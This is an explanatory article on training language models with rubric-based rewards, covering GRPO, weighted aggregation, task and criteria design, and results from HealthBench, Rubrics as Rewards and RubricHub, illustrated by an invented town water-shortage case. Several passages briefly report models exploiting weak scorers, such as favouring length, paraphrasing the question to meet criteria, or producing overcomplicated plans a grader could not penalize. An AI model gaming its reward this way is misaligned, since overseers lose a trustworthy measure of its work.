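# Scoring open-ended tasks on several criteria to train AI systems

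## Why open-ended tasks need several scores and training needs one

In reinforcement learning, an AI system produces an answer, a scorer gives the answer a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the system the policy, because it amounts to a rule for answering prompts, and they call the number the reward. When the policy is a language model, the prompt may be an equation, a programming task or a patient's question, and the reward usually comes once, after the answer is complete.

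For some tasks, a simple program can compute the score by comparing the result of a calculation with the known result or running code against a set of tests. Wolfe (2026), in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, credits much of the recent progress in language models to rewards of this kind, which are harder for a model to exploit than earlier learned scores. Such checks are useful even when the task is very hard. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a large website that takes a team of engineers years to code, though anyone can quickly check whether it works.

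A policy proposal, a research plan or a piece of medical advice has no such check. These tasks are open-ended, meaning that many answers are acceptable and there is no reference solution to match them against. Writing one good answer and measuring how closely others resemble it does not help much, because an answer can differ from the reference and still be good. Older measures such as BLEU, which counts the word sequences a text shares with a reference, therefore agree poorly with human preferences on these tasks.

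The following case is invented. A town of 40,000 people runs short of water every summer and has 2 million euros to spend on the problem. A model proposes four plans:

- **A:** drill new deep wells.
- **B:** repair leaking pipes and introduce a tariff that rises with use.
- **C:** swap treated wastewater with nearby farms, which would give up fresh water in return.
- **D:** ban the watering of gardens.

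A judge scores each plan from 0 to 1 on four criteria. Effectiveness is how far the plan would close the shortage. Originality is how much it differs from what anyone would propose first. Freedom from side effects is how well it avoids causing changes the task did not ask for. Impact on stakeholders is how it would affect people and groups, whether or not they asked for it.

The four are hard to check for different reasons. A post on the forum LessWrong, *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, warns against treating "hard to verify" as one natural category, and a reader's reply singles out tasks that are merely expensive to check. The savings from leak repair are an example, because somebody has to dig up the pipes and wait for a summer. But no amount of metering would settle whether a watering ban is fair to people with gardens.

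Each thing that the judge scores is a criterion, stated so that somebody can check it. The list of criteria for a task, usually with a weight for each, is a rubric, a word borrowed from schoolteaching. The judge may be a person, but in large training runs it is normally another language model. Aggregation is the rule that turns the judge's scores into one reward. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the usual rule as a weighted sum:

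reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

where s is the score on a criterion, w its weight and K the number of criteria. An automatic check is then just a rubric with one item, as Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, point out.

The judge could also skip the list and give each plan one overall mark, but nobody can tell from such a mark which quality earned it, and a broad question is harder to answer well. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, observed that language models are more accurate on a narrow question, such as whether a text contains an apology, than when rating the text against a long, layered policy. This supports spelling out the criteria more than it supports scoring them one at a time, since Gunjal and colleagues got their best results overall from a judge that read the whole rubric and returned a single rating.

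Training needs a single number even when an answer is scored on several criteria, and combining the scores loses information. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) note in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that answers which satisfy quite different criteria can have the same sum. With equal weights, a plan that is effective and original but careless of its neighbours may get the same total as a dull plan that does little and hurts nobody, so training would reward both equally.

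### How the reward changes the model

Many experiments with rubrics use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each prompt it runs as follows:

1. Sample a group of answers from the current policy. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question.
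2. Give each answer a reward.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each answer's reward.
4. Divide the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread.
5. Adjust the policy so that answers with a positive result become more likely and answers with a negative result less likely.

The quantity that comes out of step 4 is the advantage. For answer i in a group with rewards r it is

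Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose a policy answers a mathematics problem four times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one of the four is right, it has an advantage of about +1.7 and the other three about −0.6 each.

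Only the relative differences between rewards within a group affect training. Adding 0.2 to every reward changes no advantage, and neither does doubling every reward. If all the answers earn the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. The rubric for a task like the town's therefore has to give different scores to the plans the model actually produces. Even a rubric with sensible criteria is useless for training if all four plans score the same.

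The division in step 4 gives rare results more weight. In a group of 64 answers with 32 right, each right answer has an advantage of 1. If only one answer is right, its advantage is about 7.9. Likewise, on an easy question, one wrong answer among 63 right ones gets −7.9. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this as a bias towards questions on which the answers hardly vary, and reports a proposal to drop the division. The drawback is that a rare success on a hard question then loses most of its extra weight, and rare successes may be what the model most needs to learn from. The advantage of a single right answer falls from 7.9 to 0.98, against 0.5 for a right answer in the evenly split group.

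GRPO keeps each update small in two ways. For each token (a word or piece of a word), it divides the probability under the new policy by the probability under the old one, and it ignores any gain from pushing that ratio beyond a set range around 1. It also subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a fixed reference model. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), limits updates in similar ways, but it also trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves a good deal of memory and computation.

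In the basic version, every token of an answer receives the same advantage, because the reward doesn't indicate which part of the answer earned it. If plan B did well because of its leak repairs, despite a badly drafted tariff, training would reinforce the tariff text too.

These steps are the same wherever the reward comes from. *DeepSeekMath* used a trained reward model, and the policy's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. The reward in step 2 could also come from a program that checks results, or from a judge with a rubric if someone has decided how to combine the judge's scores into one number.

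### Whether one number can be enough

One theoretical defence of using a single number is the reward hypothesis, proposed by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. It is the hypothesis that any goal or purpose can be well described as maximizing the expected sum of one numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly when this is true. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between possible courses of events, including gambles between them, and prove that a reward can express the goal if and only if the preferences obey five axioms. Four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms of rational choice. The fifth concerns how value adds up over time, and it matters little when a single answer gets a single score at the end.

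Two of the classical axioms are hard for the town to satisfy. Completeness requires the town council to rank every pair of outcomes or judge them equally good. Bowling and colleagues distinguish judging two outcomes equally good from having no preference at all, and the council may well have no preference when it has to weigh a farmer's loss against a household's bill. Continuity requires that, for any three outcomes in order of preference, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. A council that would accept no risk to drinking water, however large the saving, violates this axiom.

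*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues against relying on a single number. It responds to a paper by Sutton and three co-authors which held that maximizing reward is enough to produce intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues argue that any decision affecting several stakeholders involves several objectives, and that a weighted sum of objectives cannot reach every reasonable compromise. Suppose one plan scores 1 and 0 on two criteria, a second scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.45 on both. If the weights add up to 1, the third plan always gets 0.45, while one of the other two always gets at least 0.5. No choice of weights makes the balanced plan win, even if everyone would prefer it.

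This is a strong objection to weighted sums but a weaker one to single numbers. Taking the lower of a plan's two scores still produces a single number, and it gives the balanced plan 0.45 and the others 0. A single number can also represent strict priority between criteria, which Vamplew and colleagues say is impossible, if the scores come in a few fixed steps and the first criterion has a large enough weight. Their stronger argument for keeping the reward as a list of numbers is that a system that learns from the separate scores can adapt quickly when priorities change, while one that has only received the total has no basis for doing so. Ordinary GRPO has to combine the list into one number before the update, and the rule for combining it determines which compromises the policy can learn.

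### From one preference score to written criteria

The first widely used way to score tasks that lack an automatic check was to learn the score from people. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3, trained a reward model on human comparisons of answers, and then used reinforcement learning to increase the scores that the reward model gave the fine-tuned model's answers. Their labelers preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The method works for any task on which people can pick the better of two answers. But a single preference combines accuracy, tone, caution and other qualities into one label, and reward models trained on such labels tend to give higher scores for surface features like length and formatting.

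Later in 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic put part of the standard into words in *Constitutional AI*. Instead of collecting human labels for harmfulness, they wrote a list of about ten principles, which they admit they chose in a fairly ad hoc way, and had a language model pick the better of two answers according to a principle. They trained a preference model on these choices and on human labels for helpfulness, and that model again produced one score. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI objected that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the AI too much discretion. They broke the desired behaviour down into statements that are either true or false of an answer, for instance that a refusal contains judgmental language. A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true, and a weighted sum of these estimates went directly into the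 reward. On a measure that combines safety with usefulness, their model scored 97.1, against 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. They could be this specific because they already had a detailed policy on what the model should refuse and how, which the town does not have.

In 2025, researchers began writing a separate rubric for each task and training on the resulting scores, including Gunjal and colleagues in medicine and science. The field has grown quickly since then. In the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) cover work on law, finance, creative writing, translation, video and software agents, including one library of more than 10,000 criteria. They define a rubric as a set of criteria that are explicit, organized, separable from one another and open to independent checking. They also argue that rubrics are better in principle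 than single rewards because they preserve feedback on each dimension. However, if a method sums the scores before the update, that feedback remains only in the judge's record, and the policy learns from the total.

Shan and Shao are more guarded about rubrics. They consider automatic checks cheaper and less subjective where they exist, as in mathematics and code, and think rubrics are best suited to tasks that call for partial credit, good explanation or safety. They list Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the commercial-scale models whose technical reports suggest rubric-like criteria somewhere in training, though developers often document the practice only in part. Shan and Shao do not attempt to rank the methods by their results because the published experiments differ too much in base model, benchmark and training method.

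## Designing tasks that have no prescribed solution

"Solve our town's water shortage" is an open request, but it isn't yet a training task. A judge that knows only this sentence can say whether a plan sounds sensible and little else. The task needs facts that limit what a good plan can look like without settling on one plan. For the town, they might be these:

| Part | In the water task | Who sees it |
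|---|---|---|
| Situation | 40,000 people run short of water every summer | Model and judge |
| Goal | Close the summer shortage | Model and judge |
| Resources and limits | 2 million euros | Model and judge |
| Affected parties | Households, people with gardens, nearby farms | Model and judge |
| Background for scoring | Engineers' estimates of leakage and of what new wells would yield | Judge only |

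*Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima et al., 2026) represents such a task as a triple (x, g, R), where x is the prompt, R is the rubric and g is the "grounding", material that only the judge receives, such as a source document, a patient's chart or a code repository. The policy writes its answer from x alone, and the judge scores the answer using x, g and R. Having the grounding makes judging easier than answering, so a fairly modest model can be the judge. Withholding it from the policy prevents the policy from earning reward by copying it. For example, a judge that has the leakage estimates can tell whether the savings claimed for plan B are realistic, but a policy that had the engineers' whole assessment could simply repeat it.

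The hidden material could be a single reference answer, but that is a narrow basis for an open task. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) compared a hidden rubric with a hidden reference answer in a related kind of training, where a teacher model that has the hidden material guides a student model that doesn't. The rubric worked better on both medical and scientific questions, presumably because it describes the whole range of good answers. A requirement can be specific and still allow many solutions. In the web-application tasks of *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026), for example, a requirement may be that a panel opens after a click, and any code that achieves this is acceptable. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) builds office tasks with separate checks for reaching the goal and staying within one's authorization.

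### Vague questions and narrow ones

*QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the wording of a question limits how good its rubric can be. For example, "Explain machine learning" has so many good answers that no list of criteria can cover them, so the rubric ends up with vague criteria that judges apply inconsistently.

Asking a language model to narrow a question can make it too narrow. One user asked what testosterone level is safe for men. The rewritten question asked for the upper limit for men aged 20 to 50 according to a particular 2018 guideline, and the rubric required the exact figure and an attribution to the guideline. All four answers sampled from the policy failed all six criteria, so their scores provided no training signal. In another case, the rewritten question referred to a complaint email that nobody had supplied, and the criteria rewarded the model for declining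 to answer. Even when the source exists and the model knows the figure, such a question has only one right answer, which a program could check by matching text.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to design the question and the rubric together, before training starts:

1. Four teacher models answer the original question. From their answers, a language model extracts key points, meaning separate pieces of knowledge that a full answer should contain. Questions on which the teachers disagree get priority.
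2. A model picks one or two key points and writes a scenario in which the answerer has to reason towards them. The scenario supplies a role, concrete data and a length limit.
3. A check discards the scenario if the key points no longer answer it, if it gives the answer away, if its constraints conflict or if its difficulty is wrong.
4. A model compares a teacher's answer with a weaker one from the policy. What the teacher included and the policy missed becomes a criterion, with a weight of 3 if it is essential and 1 if it is optional.
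5. A learnability filter keeps only those pairs of question and rubric on which the untrained policy has a pass rate between 20% and 50%.

The testosterone question became a case in which a sports doctor finds a very high reading in an Olympic powerlifter's annual check. The four sampled answers now differed on 10 of the question's 13 criteria, including whether they ruled out natural causes.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 8,000 such questions, then removed parts of the method one at a time. The scores below are from Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares models' answers to demanding prompts.

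| Training | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.0 | 51.6 |
| Rubrics on the original questions | 68.6 | 51.2 |
| Questions reworded but not narrowed | 67.1 | 51.6 |
| Scenarios without key points | 73.6 | 57.4 |
| Criteria from the teacher's answer alone | 71.1 | 53.9 |
| No learnability filter | 69.7 | 56.1 |
| Full method | 76.5 | 58.9 |

Training with rubrics on the original questions left the model slightly worse than before. With the full method, it also improved on three benchmarks of legal, moral and narrative reasoning, from an average of 56.4 to 62.7, although the training data did not specifically cover any of these fields. It lost 1.7 points on a test of strict formatting. The size of the gain depends on the evaluator. In later comparisons with a newer model as evaluator, the improvement on hard prompts was 2.6 points instead of 5.5. GLM-4.5-Air,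 a second policy from a different model family, gained 4.8 points under that newer evaluator.

The method also makes the question somewhat less open-ended. Its rewriting prompt requires the chosen key points to be the only valid core of an answer, because otherwise writing the rubric would mean guessing which good answer to describe. For the town, this might produce a scenario in which the pipes lose a third of their water at night and the council asks what to do first. The answer is to repair the leaks, so there is no originality to score.

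A task like the town's can use the detailed scenario without requiring a unique answer. The judge can then check a plan against plenty of facts, while the choice of measure stays open. This makes the scores somewhat less consistent. Zhang and colleagues sorted questions by how much the policy's answers to them varied, and judges disagreed on 12.1% of gradings in the least varied quarter and 17.6% in the most varied. The correlation between variation and disagreement was weak, about 0.1, so the loss of consistency looks acceptable where originality is one of the criteria.

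### Getting tasks in large numbers

Experts are too slow and expensive to write thousands of such tasks. Existing documents are a cheaper source, since many describe both a problem and at least one way of dealing with it.

Bhattarai and colleagues started from roughly 100,000 documents held by the US Office of Scientific and Technical Information. A language model first summarized each document's main contribution, concepts and style of reasoning. It then wrote questions and rubrics together, with instructions to make each question understandable without the document and to test understanding more than recall. A last step added expected terms and other cues for the judge. This produced about 100,000 questions, each with 5 to 10 weighted criteria. The large model had to write the questions and rubrics only once, but each training step needed 2,048 judgments (32 answers to each of 64 questions),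 so a smaller model acted as judge.

On questions kept out of training, Llama-3.1-8B initially earned 26.1% of the available reward, then 41.8% after supervised training on example answers and 71.7% after GRPO. These figures come from one run, and the same model judged both training and test answers, so part of the gain may reflect what that model tends to score highly. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, rose from 25.2%, which is no better than chance, to 33.9%. On school mathematics the gain was less than one point. The tasks are also less open than the town's, because the source passage usually contains the substance of a good answer.

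Research plans are closer to the town's problem. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write them. To create the training data, they had a language model pick out up to three new insights from each of a set of published papers. For each insight, the model described the situation the researchers faced before they had the idea, including their constraints, and drafted 15 criteria and a reference solution. A second model cut the criteria to 10 and kept the best example from each paper. This gave 6,872 training goals from machine learning papers and 6,573 from preprints in eight quantitative fields, along with a medical set.

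The planner received only the goal. A frozen copy of the same model graded its plans, with access to the rubric and the reference solution. It counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, such as being specific and not wasting effort. Goel and colleagues then asked 25 machine learning experts to compare plans for 100 goals, which took 225 hours. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons and considered 84% of the extracted criteria necessary for a good plan. However, the trained model won only 36% of comparisons on feasibility and 44% on clarity of execution. Its plans had become more complicated, and the grader was poor at detecting wasted effort. Adding limits to a task has little effect if the grader can't detect when a plan exceeds them.

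Their smaller experiments show why reference solutions work better as an aid to the judge than as a target for the model to imitate. A 4-billion-parameter model met 12.0% of the criteria before training and only 3.4% after learning to imitate the reference solutions. With rubric rewards and a stronger grader, it reached 29.7%, above the reference solutions' score of 24.1%.

When the goal and the criteria come from the same text, some criteria just restate the goal, and a model can satisfy them by paraphrasing the question. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to identify which criteria it could infer from the question alone. These made up 31% and 34% of the criteria in two of Goel and colleagues' sets. To reduce this share, *PaperGym* takes each question from a paper's goal and background, and bases the criteria on a reference answer taken from the paper's method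 and experimental design. In a set of 20,000 tasks made this way, 3.7% of the criteria could be inferred from the question. A model trained on *PaperGym* tasks won 58.1% of three-way comparisons, against 28.2% for one trained on another set of science rubrics and 13.7% for the untrained model. The two training sets also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer criteria that restate the question.

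Some overlap between the criteria and the request is legitimate. "Costs no more than 2 million euros" follows directly from the town's request, and the judge should still check it. Criteria based entirely on the known solution may penalize a good plan for differing from what the paper did. In Wang and colleagues' tests, criteria written with the reference answer in view did worse than criteria written from the question alone, and a mixture of the two did best.

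### Leaving room for answers to differ

With a weighted sum as the reward, an answer's distance from its group's mean is

rᵢ − mean(r) = Σₖ wₖ (sᵢₖ − mean(sₖ))

where sᵢₖ is the score of answer i on criterion k, and mean(sₖ) is the group's average on that criterion. If every sampled plan gets 0.8 for freedom from side effects, that criterion contributes exactly zero for every plan, whatever its weight.

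*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) reports that when all the answers in a group get the same score, it is almost always because every answer now meets every criterion, rather than because the rubric rejects them all. In *DRACO* (2026), which trains models on long tasks involving tools, the untrained model broke the rule on protecting secret values in 81.8% of attempts and the rule on allowed tools in only 2.8%. If such failures were independent, about four in five groups of eight attempts would contain no violation of the tools rule. *DRACO* drops criteria from the reward when nearly every group passes them, while *RARE* (2026) replaces them with new ones.

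Removing a criterion that most answers already meet can be a mistake. Zhang and colleagues found that general rules for a shopping assistant, such as not inventing products, added little to its measured helpfulness. But the assistant gave invented product identifiers in 29.5% of cases without these rules in the reward, compared with 7.7% with them.

A learnability filter helps only indirectly with the spread of scores. Zhang and colleagues' pass-rate range of 20% to 50% is a rule of thumb, and two other ranges they tried came within about 1.5 points of it on hard prompts. *Vela* (2026) keeps tasks with a mean score from 0.2 to 0.8. Neither range guarantees that the answers differ. If every answer meets the same four criteria out of ten, the pass rate is 40%, which is within both ranges, but all the rewards are identical. A check for spread therefore has to look at each criterion separately.

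Sometimes a prompt is too easy for the criteria to separate the answers. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (Kim, Ho and colleagues, 2026) has a second model, the tutor, compare two answers from the model being trained and add one requirement to the prompt if it can't distinguish their quality. A request for a friendly email about sick leave produced answers that all scored 100. After the tutor added a requirement to name the company's sick-leave policy, scores on the original criteria had a standard deviation of 14.9. Across three benchmarks, this method averaged 52.0, compared with 51.0 for adapting the rubric and 50.5 for leaving both prompt and rubric unchanged. Making prompts harder without looking at the model's answers averaged 50.2, slightly worse than leaving them unchanged. The tutor can also add a requirement that the model lacks the information to meet. The email prompt never gave the name of the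 sick-leave policy, and the answer presented as a success contained only a placeholder for it.

In the water task, the criterion of avoiding side effects could easily fail to separate the plans. If the prompt describes only the town, few plans will mention water anywhere else, and the judge will have no facts on which to mark them down. If the prompt says "do not harm the farms downstream", nearly every plan will include a promise to protect them.

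The remedy is to put the farms in the background facts. The request is still only to end the summer shortage, but the attached description of the area now includes the facts that groundwater feeds the stream below the town and that farms there irrigate from it in July and August. A model that connects these facts will infer that the deep wells in plan A could take the farms' water, and it may limit the pumping, compensate the farmers or choose something else. A model that misses the connection will propose the wells as before, so the plans get different scores. The judge also has a hydrologist's estimate of how far the stream would fall, which helps it distinguish a real precaution from a reassuring sentence. The task now fits what *DiscernBench* (2026) calls hidden harm, where carrying out a reasonable-sounding request would hurt somebody in a way the request doesn't reveal.

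The model must be able to infer the danger from the information it has, or its score will depend on luck. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) applies this principle in 205 test scenarios, such as a request to delete old documents to free up space when some files have no backup. Two experts checked that an agent could discover each unstated requirement without tricks and that ordinary users would expect it too. A scenario stayed in the set only if at least one leading model passed it and at least one failed. The best of 16 models met every criterion in only 48.3% of scenarios. For training, the pass/fail check should use several answers from the policy itself, because differences between models don't create any spread in scores within a group of the policy's answers.

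Language models don't reliably write such hints well. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) found that models asked to write messages from people living under unstated constraints, such as refugees without papers, tended to state the constraint outright or make it impossible to infer. A person should therefore read the town's background facts before training begins.

Encouraging originality requires a different change to the task. If a prompt about a water shortage lists leak repairs, tariffs and watering bans as options, most plans will be rearrangements of that list. It helps to delete the list and to add a limit that keeps the most obvious measure from covering the whole shortage. Too many limits would leave only one workable plan, so the designer should sample a group of plans after each change and compare their scores on every criterion. The designer should repeat this check as the model improves.

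## Writing criteria that a judge can check

If judges are asked whether a plan is "effective", each has to decide what the word means. One may consider how many litres the plan would save, and another whether the council could carry it out. A criterion has to name something that a judge can find in the plan or calculate from it, such as "by the engineers' figures, the measures would close at least half of the summer shortage". Judges who disagree can then check the figures.

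A yes-or-no item like this is easier to mark than one overall score, but it hides differences of degree. A plan that closes 55% of the shortage gets the same mark as one that closes 95%. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) let their judge give 0, 0.5 or 1, but the judge then has to decide what half-meeting an item means. The designer could instead set several thresholds, say half, three quarters and all of the shortage, with a yes-or-no item for each. Since GRPO uses only the differences in score within a group, the thresholds should lie where the model's own plans differ.

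A compound item such as "Affordable, quick to build and popular" gives one mark for three qualities, so judges can disagree on the mark even if they agree on every fact. If a plan is affordable and quick to build but unpopular, a strict judge will fail it and a lenient one will pass it. The policy also learns little from such an item. If half of the plans have each quality, independently of the others, only one plan in eight has all three, and a plan with two scores no higher than a plan with none. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires each criterion to test only one thing. A designer who splits an item into three also has to divide its weight, or the new items together will count three times as much as the original.

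### A rubric for the water task

Two items for each of the town's four criteria might look like this, though a real rubric would need more.

| Criterion | A plan meets the item if | The judge checks it against |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | its measures would close at least half of the summer shortage | Engineers' estimates |
| Effectiveness | its measures cost no more than 2 million euros in total | Local prices |
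| Originality | at least one main measure is missing from a list of common proposals | The list, which the model doesn't see |
| Originality | it uses a local resource that the prompt doesn't present as a source of water | The prompt |
| Freedom from side effects | it pumps no more groundwater in July and August than the stream can bear | Hydrologist's estimate |
| Freedom from side effects | it names a reading, such as the stream's level, at which the town would halt a measure | The plan itself |
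| Impact on stakeholders | the bill for a household's basic needs doesn't rise | Current tariff |
| Impact on stakeholders | the farms end up no worse off, counting any compensation | Farms' irrigation records |

Every item applies to every plan. An item such as "If the plan drills wells, it limits the pumping" would leave the judge unsure how to mark plan D, which drills none. The item that limits groundwater use avoids this problem because plan D meets it.

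A bad item would be "The plan protects the environment and is fair to everyone affected". It combines two criteria, "fair" has no agreed test, and a lenient judge could accept a plan that promises both in one sentence. To fix it, the designer asks what environmental damage and what unfairness are likely in this case. The environmental half then becomes the limit on groundwater, and the fairness half becomes the items on household bills and farms. The fairness items leave out people with gardens, but a reader can see that gap and add an item.

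### Criteria written by physicians

HealthBench, a medical test from OpenAI, uses a large set of criteria written by experts. According to the documentation of Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version that the UK AI Security Institute publishes, OpenAI developed the test with 262 physicians from 60 countries. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations about health, each with its own criteria, for a total of more than 48,000. About 39% of them concern completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% awareness of context, 8% communication and 4% following instructions. A smaller version uses only 34 critical behaviours on which physicians strongly agreed.

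Each criterion is worth positive or negative points. A judge model marks each one separately, and the score is the net points earned divided by the total positive points available. One illustrative rubric is for answering a woman with diabetes who is afraid of needles and asks about starting insulin. An answer earns 5 points for explaining why doctors prescribe insulin, 7 for covering safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about doses. It loses 8 for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical. An answer that does everything right except for inventing one clinical fact scores (22 − 8)/22, or 0.64.

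Physicians who answered without AI scored 0.13 on HealthBench, while the leading models of April 2025 scored 0.49. One likely reason is that the rubrics list everything a thorough answer might contain, whereas a doctor typing a reply keeps to the main point. The individual criteria are credible because experts wrote them, but a high total can still reflect thoroughness more than medical judgment.

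Negative points are mathematically unnecessary. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that any negative item has a positive equivalent. Replacing "−8 for inventing a fact" with "+8 for inventing nothing" adds 8 points to every answer, and adding the same amount to every reward in a group has no effect in GRPO.

In practice, judges mark penalties less accurately than positive items. A judge can confirm that a warning is present by finding one sentence, but it has to check every sentence to confirm that an answer invents nothing. When Li and colleagues trained a model with positive items only, it scored 66.2 on HealthBench, against 63.2 when the rubrics also contained penalties. They attribute the difference to the judge's errors on negative items. The town can't leave out harm, but it can replace "does not damage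 the stream" with a numeric pumping limit that the judge can check.

### Rubrics as Rewards

Few projects can recruit hundreds of physicians. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues had language models write the criteria instead. GPT-4o wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts and o3-mini for about 20,000 scientific ones. The model received the question and a reference answer, which stood in for an expert's guidance. Its instructions asked for 7 to 20 items that a non-expert could check without looking anything up, and the average came to 7.5. Each item belonged to one of four categories:

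| Category | What it covers | Weight when written | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | Facts or safety checks without which the answer is invalid | 5 | 1.0 |
| Important | Reasoning, completeness or clarity that strongly affects quality | 3 to 4 | 0.7 |
| Optional | Helpful style or extra depth | 1 to 2 | 0.3 |
| Pitfall | Common mistakes or omissions | −1 or −2 | 0.9 |

Gunjal and colleagues phrase pitfalls as mistakes avoided, so pitfalls have a positive weight in training. It is easy to get the sign wrong, as their two published examples show. Both have a weight of −1, but one describes a fault (the answer does not mention the risks of correcting a patient's blood acidity too fast) and the other describes a virtue (the answer must not make a wrong assumption). If the first had a positive weight, a judge that took it literally would reward the omission.

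The scientific example has another defect. Its question is about how "immulcifiers" (apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers") affect solubility, and the rubric item for explaining them has a weight of 4. The one-sentence reference answer doesn't mention them, so the generator must have taken this item from the question.

Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of turning the items into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each item as 0 or 1, and the reward is the weighted sum of the marks divided by the sum of the weights. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads all the items with their categories and rates the whole answer from 1 to 10, and the program rescales that rating to between 0 and 1.

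The medical example suggests why the second way might work better. A patient's blood is dangerously acidic. The standard formula gives 780 units of bicarbonate, but the safe advice is to start with about 150. Suppose an answer calculates the dose correctly but recommends giving all 780 units. It meets the essential item on the formula and the important item on the patient's data. It misses the essential item on safe dosing, as well as the items on the reason for a partial correction, an optional remark and the pitfall.

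Another important item asks for the steps of the calculation "before noting the adjusted dose for safety". The answer meets only the first half of this compound item. The reward is 2.4/5.3 = 0.45 if the judge gives credit for the half that is met and 1.7/5.3 = 0.32 if not. Either way, dangerous advice earns a substantial part of the reward. Missing an "essential" item is supposed to invalidate the answer, but a weighted sum doesn't enforce this, whereas a judge giving one overall rating can.

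Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, using GRPO for 300 steps. They sampled 16 answers per prompt and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The two main baselines also used a judge but no rubric. In one, the judge gave each answer an overall mark from 1 to 10. In the other, it first compared the answer with the reference answer.

Implicit aggregation beat the plain overall mark by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions. These gains are relative, so for a model that answers about a third of the GPQA questions correctly, 7% is two or three percentage points. Implicit aggregation had a small advantage over the judge with a reference answer on both tests.

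A further experiment held out 1,000 HealthBench conversations for testing and trained on about 3,500 of the others, for which physicians' own rubrics were available:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall mark | 23.9% |
| Overall mark with reference answer | 31.7% |
| Generated rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
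| Generated rubric, with reference answer | 35.9% |

The model's rubrics did about as well as the physicians' if the model saw a good answer first. Without one, its rubrics were barely better than scoring with a reference answer and an overall mark. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from the reference answer, so a town with no solved example of its problem can't count on that gain.

The four categories mattered less than their detailed definitions suggest. In another set of runs, the full rubrics and the rubrics without pitfalls both led to a score of 37.2%. Keeping only the essential items lowered the score to 34.9%, but removing the category labels raised it to 38.8%.

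Gunjal and colleagues also tried one general rubric for every prompt, which covered whether the answer was correct, complete, concise and helpful. It did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. Shao and colleagues found the same when they trained a model to research questions on the web and write long reports. After 500 training steps with general criteria, the model's average score on four tests had barely changed, from 54.7 to 54.8, and its scores on three of the four had fallen. The average reached 55.6 with rubrics that a model wrote for each question from memory, and 56.7 with rubrics written after a web search. General rules are still useful as a supplement. The shopping assistant, for example, invented fewer products when the reward included a rule against doing so.

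### More items and finer ones

RubricHub is a collection of about 110,000 questions with automatically generated rubrics. Li and colleagues built the rubrics in three stages. First, several models separately write criteria from the question and a sample answer, following a list of principles. The second stage merges their rubrics and removes duplicates and conflicts. The third compares two of the best answers and adds criteria for whatever makes an answer exceptional. For example, "Is the code correct?" might become a check that the code handles a rare case without slowing down.

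Rubrics for medicine and writing ended up with more than 30 items on average. To see what each stage contributed, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on successive versions:

| Rubrics | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 22.8 |
| Direct generation by one model | 60.9 |
| With principles and a sample answer | 63.8 |
| With several models | 65.0 |
| With criteria for exceptional answers | 66.2 |

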